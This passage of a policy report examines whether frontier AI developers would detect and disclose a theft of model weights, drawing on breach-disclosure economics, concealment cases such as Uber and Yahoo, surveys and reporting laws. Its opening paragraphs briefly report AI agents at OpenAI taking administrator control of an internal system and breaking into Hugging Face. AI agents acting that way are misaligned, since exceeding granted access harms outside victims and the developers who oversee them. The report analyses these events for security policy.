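If every secret comes out eventually, *q* is 1 and the estimate is 50%. If one in ten comes out, the estimate is 91%. Adding one disclosed case each for Anthropic and Meta lowers these estimates to 25% and 77%. There are too few cases to support any of these percentages, and nobody knows *q*. The estimate depends far more on how often secrets come out than on the known cases.

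Single cases are more useful for disproving general claims. OpenAI did not tell the police when someone stole its research, so frontier developers do not always report such thefts to them. The events of 27 June show that a company does not always stop the activity that sets off its alarm. It would also be too pessimistic to assume that smaller companies cannot detect and disclose attacks, since Hugging Face, which is much smaller than OpenAI, noticed a fast, novel attack within days and published a notice the same week.

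OpenAI's 12-day lag may not carry over to a theft of weights. The lag could be longer for espionage, because a careful spy would leave fewer signs than hundreds of agents posting tens of thousands of messages. It could also be shorter, because the agents were working in a research environment where odd behaviour was normal. A developer probably watches its weight store more closely and has fewer innocent explanations for what it sees there.

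Two breaches that OpenAI discovered in July 2026 allow a rough comparison. On 5 July, it discovered that agents had taken administrator control of one of its internal systems. It told the maker of the software the next day, but told the public about a month later, after the attack on Hugging Face had made the subject unavoidable. On 20 July, it discovered that agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. The difference need not reflect a wish to hide anything, since the second breach was more serious and few companies announce every internal failure. But by then Hugging Face had already published a notice, called in law enforcement and found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so OpenAI could hardly have expected its involvement to stay secret. A company that discovered a theft of its own weights would usually be in the position OpenAI was in on 5 July,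 with no outside victim who already knew.

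## Why companies stay silent, and how often they do

When a company discovers that someone has copied its weights and nobody outside knows yet, it can weigh the harm of disclosing the theft against the risk that it comes out anyway. A legal duty to report adds the consequences of breaking the law to this calculation, but the company can still decide to stay silent.

### The costs of telling

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) uses the term "disclosure costs" for the losses a company expects once others hear of a breach, plus the paperwork of reporting it, but not the damage from the breach itself. A developer whose weights have been stolen has lost exclusive control of the model whether or not it announces the theft, so in the short run an announcement mostly adds to its losses.

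A company that discloses a theft may lose some customers. Stealing the weights would not normally give the thief customers' files, but a hospital or bank might worry that someone who reached the weights could also reach its documents. Government agencies would probably ask harder questions, and could suspend a supplier's contract if a foreign state had stolen its weights. No frontier developer is known to have faced this situation, so any estimate of the loss is a guess.

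Shareholders may sue a company that discloses a theft. A state-backed group stole source code from F5, a maker of networking products, which disclosed the theft on 15 October 2025. By the end of December, investors had brought a class action, according to Hagens Berman (2025), a law firm that represents shareholders. The suit covers people who bought shares as early as October 2024, more than nine months before F5 discovered the intrusion. The law firm is also investigating whether F5 told investors in time, so a company can also face a claim that it disclosed a theft too late.

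A developer would also worry about politics, because a confirmed theft would strengthen the case for government control of AI security. A theft would be especially awkward for a company that had argued that weights should not be released openly because adversaries would use them.

Announcing a theft can also help the thief. A spy who learns that the victim has noticed can erase traces or switch to another way in. The announcement could also confirm to a buyer that the files on offer are genuine, and show other intelligence services that the company's defences can fail. If the case goes to trial, the proceedings may reveal more of the secret. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021), a study of stolen trade secrets, lists this risk among the reasons victims do not go to the FBI, along with embarrassment and the wish to protect business relationships. *Snatched secrets* (Basuchoudhary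 and Searle, 2019) cites an older survey in which 48% of respondents gave bad publicity as a reason for not reporting a computer break-in to law enforcement.

### Share prices after a breach

Researchers have often used event studies to measure one of these costs, the effect on a company's share price. An event study compares the change in share price around an announcement with the change expected from the wider market's movements. The difference is called the abnormal return.

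The falls in market value after ordinary breaches are mostly small. Laube and Böhme cite an early study that found an average loss of 2.1% within two days. Searle and Vivian cite a later study of personal data breaches that found a temporary fall of only 0.3%. They also cite a review of 45 studies, 76% of which found a statistically significant effect, usually a fall. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the market reacted only briefly when companies disclosed a hack for the first time, but that the attacks affected the companies' policies for up to five years.

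Many of these studies have little bearing on weight theft because they concern personal data. *Risk Management Reputation and Cyber attacks*, for example, covers only attacks from 2005 to 2017 in which an outsider caused a loss of personal information. A company that loses customers' records has to notify the customers and perhaps compensate them, whereas losing its own secrets mainly harms the company itself.

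Searle and Vivian's study is the main one on stolen trade secrets. They searched the records of all 94 US federal district courts and found 214 criminal trade-secret cases between 1996 and 2020. In 103 of these, the victim was a listed company with usable share prices. Over the 11 days around the first public mention of the theft, the average abnormal return was between −0.04% and −0.15%, depending on the method, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2001 study had found a fall of 0.89% on the day of the news, but it covered only 11 cases.

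Cases varied widely around the average. Searle and Vivian gave each case one point if the victim also brought a civil suit, one if the thief was an outsider, one if the secret was in the top third by value ($12 million or more) and one if a company was among the defendants. Shares generally fell further in cases with higher scores.

| Severity score | Average abnormal return over 11 days |
|---|---|
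| 0 | +1.4% to +1.6% |
| 1 | −0.3% to −0.6% |
| 2 | −3.0% to −4.3% |
| 3 | −6.4% to −10.0% |
| 4 | −7.0% to −9.6% |

A foreign intelligence service that stole a leading model's weights would score at least two points, one for being an outsider and one for the value of the secret. A 3% fall would take $30 billion off the value of a $1 trillion company. Companies that spend heavily on research, as frontier developers do, also did somewhat worse than others in the study, losing 1.2% to 1.6%.

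These figures should be read with caution. The high scores rest on few cases, since only seven of the thefts in this part of the analysis involved a corporate defendant. One was the theft from American Superconductor, whose shares fell about 15% over the 11 days, but that company was also losing its largest customer. Most of the stolen secrets were worth far less than a frontier model, with a typical value (the geometric mean) of $2.7 million. Every case had also led to a prosecution, so investors learned of the theft and of a suspect at about the same time, and may have expected the courts to limit the damage. They would have no reason to expect that if the thief were a foreign state.

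F5 offers a closer comparison. Its shares fell 10.7%, from $330.75 at the close on the day of the disclosure to $295.35 at the next day's close, according to Kessler Topaz's *F5, Inc. Securities Fraud Investigation*, a notice from another shareholders' law firm. But the thieves had also taken details of unfixed flaws in products that F5's customers rely on. A senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" break-ins, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). A theft of weights would not put an AI developer's customers in the same immediate danger, so the developer's shares might fall less. However, a leading model probably makes up more of a developer's value than the stolen portions of source code did of F5's.

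### Uber and Yahoo

A company that says nothing avoids these losses only if the breach stays secret. Uber and Yahoo both kept quiet about very large breaches that later became public.

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an earlier breach. According to prosecutors, Sullivan arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. He also had them sign an agreement that falsely said they had taken no data.

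Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. In 2018 it paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted a prison sentence, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison.

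Yahoo's security staff learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, staff referred to this data as the company's "crown jewels". Yahoo told the public 21 months later, in September 2016, while Verizon was buying its main business. Yahoo's market value fell by nearly $1.3 billion. After Yahoo disclosed a second, larger breach, Verizon cut its price by $350 million, to about $4.5 billion.

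In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million for misleading investors. Shareholders won $80 million in one settlement, and former directors and officers settled another case for $29 million. The general counsel resigned and the chief executive lost her bonus. A board committee found that the legal team had known enough in 2014 to investigate further and had failed to do so, but it did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed the information. So a company can stay silent for almost two years without anyone clearly deciding that it should.

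Both secrets came out while control of the company was changing hands. A new chief executive or buyer has less reason to protect the people who kept the secret, and may inherit the liability if the secret comes out later. Frontier developers also change executives, sell shares and merge, so a theft hidden by one group of managers may come out under their successors.

Sullivan was convicted after misleading an investigation that was already under way. A security chief who kept quiet about stolen weights would not commit the same crime if no agency was investigating and no law required a report. Still, personal liability may influence managers more than a fine does, because shareholders pay the fine.

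### Leaks, and the help a silent company gives up

Employees can also reveal a theft. If *n* people know about it and each has an independent chance *r* of telling a journalist or an official, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 1%, a theft known to 12 people has an 11% chance of coming out, and one known to 500 people has a 99% chance. The independence assumption is unrealistic because employees influence each other, and 1% may be too high, given how long OpenAI's staff kept the forum breach out of the press. Still, the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know, so a company that wants to hide a theft would tell few of its staff, which also makes the theft harder to investigate.

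A company that doesn't go to the authorities gives up their help, which can be worth a lot to victims of ransomware. According to ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising*, the FBI says that since 2022 it has provided thousands of keys to unlock victims' encrypted files and has saved victims more than $800 million in payments. The authorities can't offer comparable help with stolen weights, because no key can delete the thief's copy. They might still be able to tell the company who the thief was, whether the intruder was still in its systems and whether other developers had lost weights in the same way. A developer that already suspected a foreign state would probably value the first two answers, while the third would mostly help its competitors.

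Some of the harm from a company's silence falls on others. According to the Justice Department, the hackers whom Uber paid went on to break into Lynda.com, an online training business. Basuchoudhary and Searle describe a wider effect, the "under-reporting loop". Victims report too few crimes, so the government underestimates the problem and polices it less effectively. Crime then grows, and future victims have even less reason to expect help.

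### Good reasons to wait

Some delays are justified. Investigators may want to watch an intruder to find every way into the network. The company also needs time to learn what the thief took, and an early, mistaken announcement may do more harm than a later, accurate one. If the thief used a flaw in common software, announcing the theft before a fix is ready could lead others to exploit it.

F5 discovered its intruders on 9 August 2025 and told the public 67 days later. In its securities filing, F5 (2025) said that the Justice Department had decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. The SEC allows such delays when immediate disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. The decision came 34 days after the discovery, so it does not by itself explain why F5 said nothing in the first month.

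The Justice Department had to know about the breach to approve the delay. An ongoing investigation is often a good reason to delay telling the public, but rarely a good reason to keep a breach from the authorities. A developer that found its weights stolen could tell the FBI within a day and the public two months later without putting the investigation at risk.

### When silence is cheaper

A simple model combines these costs. Suppose that telling costs the company an amount *C*. If it keeps quiet, the theft surfaces anyway with probability *p*. The company then suffers the same loss *C*, plus a penalty *F* for having concealed the theft. The penalty includes fines, settlements and lost trust. The expected cost of silence is *p*(*C* + *F*), so silence is cheaper when

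*p*(*C* + *F*) < *C*, or *F* < *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If disclosing a theft costs $500 million (*C*) and a hidden theft has a 20% chance of becoming public, silence is cheaper unless the penalty exceeds $2 billion. The table shows the penalty at which disclosure and silence cost the same, with *C* kept at $500 million.

| Chance that a hidden theft surfaces | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 5% | $9.5 billion |
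| 20% | $2 billion |
| 50% | $500 million |
| 80% | $125 million |

All these inputs are illustrative. For a company worth $1 trillion, $500 million is 0.05% of its value, less than many of the share-price falls above. If *C* were $5 billion, every penalty in the table would be ten times larger.

Past penalties have been far lower. If Uber's $148 million settlement were the whole penalty and disclosure cost $500 million, silence would have been cheaper unless the chance of discovery was above 500/648, or 77%. For Yahoo, the SEC's fine and the two shareholder settlements total $144 million. With the $1.3 billion fall in its market value as the cost of disclosure, the break-even chance is 90%. These comparisons are crude because part of each sum was for the breach itself, and Yahoo's shares might have fallen by a different amount if it had disclosed the breach in 2014. Even so, they suggest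 that a manager who cared only about the company's money would often have kept quiet. The state laws that now cover frontier developers set fines of a few million dollars at most, which would hardly change the result.

Even if the theft surfaces, the company may also escape the penalty by saying that it never noticed. Laube and Böhme note that a security audit cannot distinguish a company that concealed a breach from one that missed it. If investigators could prove concealment only half the time, the break-even penalty in the main example would double to $4 billion. The excuse would be especially believable for a weight theft, because a skilled thief leaves little evidence. It also gives companies a reason not to look too hard for thefts, since failing to report an undiscovered theft is not concealment.

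Help from the authorities, by contrast, would lower the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile. If that help were worth $100 million to a company that reported at once, the net cost of reporting would be $400 million. The break-even penalty would then fall from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, because a company caught staying silent would not get that help.

The model treats the company as one decision-maker, but the people who decide have their own interests. A security chief may be fired for reporting a theft or prosecuted for hiding it. An executive with a large shareholding may want to sell before the news is public. Some companies disclose even when silence seems to be in their interest, as Google did in 2010 when most other targets of the same hacking campaign kept quiet. The model is more useful for identifying what a law would have to change than for predicting what a particular company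 will do.

### How often companies keep quiet

Researchers can't count concealed breaches directly, so they rely on breaches that come out later, victims the police find themselves, and surveys.

Three accounting researchers studied how companies withhold news of cyber-attacks by looking at attacks that later became public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on news of an attack while withholding it from investors, but did so less when state law clearly required them to report the attack. In an earlier study, the same researchers measured how often companies withheld attacks, using 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known of it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then revealed it. Companies had disclosed 143 attacks and withheld 47. The other 86 were too minor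 to matter to investors. The researchers found no sign that law enforcement had asked for silence in any of the 47 cases.

The withheld attacks were more serious. In the month after the news, share prices fell by an average of 3.56% for withheld attacks and 0.72% for disclosed ones. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, but the difference remained when the researchers tried to correct for this. The companies' own damage estimates were also higher for withheld attacks, at 1.81% of market value compared with 0.62% for disclosed ones, although only 32 companies in the two groups gave an estimate.

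The researchers used share prices to estimate how strongly investors must suspect a hidden attack before managers disclose one. They assumed that managers disclose an attack if doing so would lower the share price by less than some threshold. Disclosed attacks lowered it by 0.72% on average. If those losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice the average, or 1.44%. Staying silent also lowers the share price, because investors mark the shares down by the probability that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average hidden loss of 3.56%. At the threshold, disclosure and silence lower the share price equally, so the probability is 1.44/3.56, or about 40%.

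This 40% measures investors' suspicion, not the share of attacks that companies hide. It means that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a good chance that one has happened. Investors in a frontier developer would rarely have reason to suspect a weight theft. If they thought there was a 5% chance that the company was hiding one, and expected the same 3.56% loss, staying silent would lower the company's value by only about 0.18%. Its managers would then disclose only thefts they expected to cost less than that, and the theft of a flagship model would probably cost far more.

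The study also found that companies that withheld news of attacks had fewer stock analysts following them, an average of about 10 compared with 14 for those that disclosed. Companies in high-tech industries were more likely to disclose. Both findings suggest that a well-known AI developer would be more open than the average company. But analysts study accounts and products, so they could not see that someone had copied a file.

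Of the 190 attacks that were not immaterial, companies withheld 47 (25%). The true share is probably higher, because the data omit attacks that companies hid successfully. If only one withheld attack in five becomes public, the 47 known cases represent 235 withheld attacks, or 62% of the new total.

For seven months, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom the gang was attacking. FBI director Christopher Wray estimated that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). This estimate avoids the main weakness of the share-price study because it includes victims who stayed silent.

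The Hive figure is harder to apply to AI developers. Most of the victims were schools, hospitals and other critical services in the United States, many without a large legal or security team. They also had a strong reason to call the FBI, which could give them keys to recover their files. A frontier developer could report a theft more easily but would gain less from doing so. The 20% also covers only reports to law enforcement, not public disclosures.

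Surveys of security staff suggest that employers often ask them to keep breaches quiet. The security company Bitdefender commissions an independent survey each year. The 2026 edition covered more than 1,200 IT and security professionals, split evenly between practitioners and decision-makers (Bitdefender, *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes*, 2026). About half had experienced a breach or other security incident in the previous 12 months. *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026) reports that 55.2% of that group said someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential when they should have disclosed it. The rate was highest in the United States.

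Sussman compares this with 42% in 2023 and 57.6% in 2025, and concludes that the pressure has persisted. But the 2023 and 2026 figures may not be comparable. Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023) reports the 42% as a share of everyone surveyed, including people whose employers had not had a recent breach. Calculated the same way, the 2026 figure would be about 28%. The 2023 survey also seems to have asked about respondents' whole careers rather than a single year, so we can't tell from the two figures whether concealment has become more common.

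In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents said someone had told them to keep quiet, and 30% said they had done so. Neither figure measures the share of breaches that companies conceal, because several colleagues may have described the same breach, respondents may have been wrong about what the law required, and the company may have reported the breach later. Bitdefender also sells products to prevent breaches, and Sussman's article ends by recommending prevention.

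The newest official figures come from the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. Of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year, 40% had reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation. Among charities the figure was 36%. Businesses that reported to someone other than an IT provider or parent company still seldom went to the authorities. Of these, 6% told the police and fewer than 0.5% told the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical experts. Banks and card companies were the most common choice, at 26%.

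Most of the unreported incidents did little harm. The survey counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and the most common type was a fraudulent email. The median cost of a business's worst incident was zero. Of the businesses that did not report, 72% said the incident wasn't significant enough. Another 10% did not know whom to tell, but a frontier developer's lawyers could presumably find out. So although the survey is good evidence that organisations rarely report trivial incidents, we can't infer much from it about what they do after a serious one.

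These studies measure different things, so their results shouldn't be averaged. The share-price study is the most relevant to a large company with a serious secret. It suggests that these companies disclose somewhere between a third and three-quarters of the attacks that matter, depending on how many hidden attacks become public. The law required many of those disclosures because the attackers had taken personal data. A company whose weights were stolen might have no such obligation, and would have more to lose by disclosing.

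### What silence proves

The lack of any confirmed theft of model weights is reassuring only to the extent that the public was likely to hear of one.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that a theft has occurred at a particular company. Suppose also that the company would detect a theft with a probability of 50%, and that a theft it detected would become public with a probability of 30%. If there was a theft, the chance that the public has heard of it is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, so the chance of silence is 85%. If there was no theft, silence is certain, leaving aside false reports. The probability of a theft, given silence, is then

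(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.425/0.925 ≈ 46%.

Hearing nothing lowers the estimate by only four percentage points, and all three inputs are assumptions. The 30% chance of disclosure is slightly below the low end of the range from the share-price study, because a weight theft often involves no personal data. The 50% chance of detection is just a round number between the fast and slow cases in the record.

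An estimate of whether a state has already stolen a leading model depends much more on the starting belief than on the lack of news about a theft. Someone who began at 10% would end at 8.6%, and someone who began at 90% would end at 88%. Two people who disagree will therefore still disagree after years of silence, and the silence doesn't prove either of them right.

Better detection alone would not make a company's silence much more informative. If the company were certain to detect a theft but had only a 30% chance of disclosing it, silence would lower the estimated chance of a theft from 50% to 41%. If it were certain to disclose a theft it detected but had only a 50% chance of detecting one, the estimate would fall to 33%. With both chances at 90%, the estimate would fall to 16%, and silence would be real evidence that the weights were safe.

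## What general breach-reporting laws cover, and whether they work

If companies often lose less by staying silent about a weight theft than by disclosing it, a legal duty to report is the obvious remedy. Many countries already require companies to report security breaches, but most of these laws are meant to protect people whose personal data has leaked. A few instead serve investors or protect essential services, military secrets or nuclear material.

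### Personal data in California and Europe

California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in July 2003. A business must tell Californians when it knows or reasonably believes that someone has acquired their unencrypted personal information without permission. Personal information originally meant a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number or the details needed to use a bank account. Legislators later added items such as medical records. Since January 2026, the business has had 30 days from discovering the breach to send the notices. If more than 500 residents need one, it must also send a copy to the state's attorney general.

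Model weights do not fit this definition, so a developer that lost only its weights would not have to notify anyone. The omission follows from the law's purpose. A draft of Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* quotes the Californian legislator Joe Simitian, who wanted the law to help people protect themselves and give database owners a reason to improve their security. People can close an account if their bank details leak, but they can't take a comparable step if a model is stolen.

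By the end of 2009, 45 states had such laws, and the rest had followed by 2018. According to the same draft, at least 25 states required a notice once an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data, while others required one only if harm to consumers seemed likely. A harm test spares people unnecessary notices, but it lets the company judge how likely harm is, even though the company would prefer not to send notices. Some maximum penalties were also small, at $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Florida.

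The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives companies much less time. A company must report a breach of personal data to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can report what it knows and add details later. If the risk to people is high, the company must tell them too. The maximum fine for failing to report is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Dutch authority fined Booking.com only €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

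European law defines personal data more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person, so a theft of model weights might count as a reportable breach. Language models can memorise parts of their training text, including names and addresses. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer might therefore have to report the theft of its weights if the model would reveal such details, but not if the developer had filtered them out, however dangerous the model was.

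### The measured effects of notification laws

Researchers have mostly tested whether these laws reduce identity theft, as they were intended to. The published version of the study, by Romanosky and colleagues (2011), used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, with 800 observations from 50 states over 16 half-year periods. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in a state after adoption with the change in states that had no law yet. They used a fixed-effects regression, which removes lasting differences between states and trends common to all states.

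Adopting a breach-reporting law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. A draft of the study put the figure at 5.7%, and a 2008 version by Romanosky and colleagues, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Breaches at companies caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known, so a 6.1% cut in those would reduce the total by at most about 2%. The data are also weak, because only some victims complain and 56% of those in one survey did not know how the thief had got their details.

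Later work suggests that the effects vary widely between laws. Kesari (2024) used the same commission's complaint data from 2000 onwards and compared each state that changed its law with a weighted mix of other states. Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, according to the abstract, which the campaign group Public Citizen reprinted. Requiring basic notices to consumers had small effects, as did letting consumers sue. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%. The increase might mean that too many notices do harm, or only that people who receive one check their accounts and complain more often.

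It is harder to measure whether the laws make companies more secure, because forced disclosure also puts more breaches into the statistics. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies had significantly fewer breaches under the laws, and that they more often appointed executives with IT expertise and fixed weak controls. Extra reporting could explain why the first study found no improvement, but it would also mean that the second understated the fall. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still called the question "far from settled".

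This research gives only limited support to a similar law for weights. Public notices of a weight theft would have to work mainly by making developers invest in security, and the studies disagree about that effect. Kesari's result for regulators is more encouraging, although handling a stolen AI model is a very different job from handling leaked bank details, as state officials do now.

### What listed companies must tell investors

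In 2023 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to publicly disclose any "material" cybersecurity incident, whatever kind of data the intruder took. The company must file the disclosure under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact, according to *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If some of this is still unknown, the company must amend the filing within four business days of finding out, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Both firms advise companies on such filings.

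The company decides whether an incident is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, quoted in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. The theft of a flagship model should meet that test at a company that sells little else, but a company with many other large businesses could more plausibly conclude that the theft is not material. The rule requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay but sets no fixed deadline, so the four-day reporting period may start weeks after the company discovers the theft.

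The US attorney general grants national security delays like the one F5 received, initially for up to 30 days, and can extend them. When F5 filed, it said the break-in had not materially affected its operations and that it was still assessing the financial effect. Companies can therefore use Item 1.05 to disclose a serious theft of technology before they know its financial effect.

Only 26 companies had filed under Item 1.05 by the end of 2024, according to *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review by the law firm Debevoise. Seven named a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so later. In May 2024, SEC staff asked companies to use a different heading, Item 8.01, for incidents they had not judged material. Six companies had used it that year before the request, and 28 used it afterwards. Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide,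 says that companies sometimes choose it when news of an incident is already out. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum detail.

By 12 November 2025, Block had counted 54 filings from 36 companies. On average, their shares fell by 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Block counts every filing as a separate incident, although the three from UnitedHealth seem to be about a single attack. Still, the figures suggest that a very large developer might have less to fear from a filing than a small company would.

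The SEC has occasionally punished companies for vague accounts of stolen code. In October 2024 it fined Mimecast, an email security company, $990,000, partly because Mimecast had not disclosed what kind of code hackers had taken. The break-in predated Item 1.05, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors.

The SEC may repeal or narrow Item 1.05. Trade groups have petitioned the agency to repeal it, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked for it to be rescinded or narrowed. SEC Chairman Atkins was already reviewing disclosure rules, and said in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that the aim was to avoid forcing companies to disclose immaterial information. The rule was still in effect in June 2026, when River Financial filed a report that it then amended three times.

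### Attacks on essential services

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 so that the US government would learn of attacks while it could still help. Under the Act, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

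That duty has not started, because CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) inferred from the agency's public meetings in June 2026 that the final rule might differ from the 2024 proposal. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still there on 10 November, and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. There is therefore no evidence on whether companies will comply, more than four years after the Act passed.

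The 2024 proposal would cover a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, which seems broad enough to include stolen weights if the developer counts as critical infrastructure. CISA could not fine a company for failing to report, but it could ask for information, issue a subpoena and have the Justice Department enforce it in court. The Act exempts reports from public-records requests and stops regulators from punishing a company based solely on its report. CISA hopes the reports will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. When the agency expanded its voluntary reporting form in November, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that an attack detected by one organization helps protect others.

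Under the EU's equivalent, a directive called NIS2, a company in a covered sector must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident is normally significant if it could seriously disrupt the company's services, cause it severe financial loss or do considerable damage to others.

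A 2024 EU regulation also requires cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses to report incidents that have caused, or could cause, the theft of their trade secrets. Of all the general laws, this comes closest to requiring companies to report stolen weights and research secrets, since both can qualify as trade secrets if the company protects them. But it covers only the company's own secrets. If a thief copied a developer's weights from a cloud provider's machines, the provider would have to report the theft only if it met another criterion, such as damage to the provider's customer.

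EU member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline, so many companies have had to report incidents under NIS2 for only a short time. It is too soon to tell how many incidents they fail to report.

### Military secrets and nuclear material

A standard clause in US defence contracts requires contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about any cyber incident that affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it, even if the harm is only potential. They must also preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can ask to examine them, and government investigators may then find something the company missed. The clause would not normally cover the theft of a commercial model's weights from a system that holds no defence information.

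The Pentagon does not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot judge how fully contractors comply. The government is preparing to extend a similar duty to contractors for other agencies. Starks (2026) reported in October, in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, that forthcoming rules would require these contractors to report breaches within 72 hours if they handle certain sensitive but unclassified information.

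Nuclear companies have the shortest deadline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires anyone licensed to hold plutonium or enriched uranium to notify it within one hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft. This requirement predates the general overhaul of NRC regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

Even a one-hour deadline does not help until someone notices the loss, so nuclear regulators also require licensees to keep records of their material and count it. But this can fail. In 2000 the operator of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut realised that it could not account for two spent fuel rods, which its records had last shown in 1980, and the NRC fined it $288,000. Counting would not reveal that someone had copied a weight file, so a developer would instead have to record every copy and every access.

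| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's notification law | Someone acquires unencrypted personal information | 30 days from discovery | Affected residents; attorney general if more than 500 | None; the attorney general posts notices | Lawsuits and state penalties |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority; affected people if risk is high | Authorities do not normally publish reports | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
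| SEC Item 1.05 | Company judges an incident material | 4 business days from that judgement | Investors, through a public filing | None, but the attorney general can delay the filing | SEC fines; shareholder lawsuits |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident at a covered operator | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for ransoms | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests | Subpoena, then court action |
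| NIS2 | Significant incident; for some digital firms, theft of trade secrets | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National authority or response team | Mostly confidential; authorities can inform the public | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important firms |
| Defence contract clause | Incident affecting protected defence information or systems | 72 hours from discovery | Pentagon | Pentagon protects the contractor's information | Loss of contract; fraud claims |
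| Nuclear material rule | Loss, theft or attempted theft | 1 hour from discovery | NRC | NRC publishes many reports but withholds security details | Fines; loss of licence |

### Warning victims or informing a government

A notice to victims is useful if they can act on it. People can cancel a bank card, and F5's customers could install security updates. After a weight theft, the people a thief might later harm are unknown, and could do little even if warned. A notice would be more useful to other developers, who could search for the same intruder, and to a government, which could prepare for misuse of the model.

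Those tasks call for an early report, which may be incomplete or wrong. A company can more easily send such a report to an agency that keeps it confidential than publish it to customers and investors. Confidentiality also lowers the penalty needed to make reporting cheaper than silence. In the earlier example, disclosing a theft cost $500 million and a hidden theft had a 20% chance of surfacing, so silence was cheaper unless the penalty for concealment exceeded $2 billion. Suppose a confidential report costs $10 million in staff time and legal fees and does not affect the chance of a leak. The company faces a 20% risk of losing $500 million whether or not it reports, so it has to weigh only the $10 million against a 20% chance of the penalty. Reporting is therefore cheaper if the penalty exceeds $50 million.

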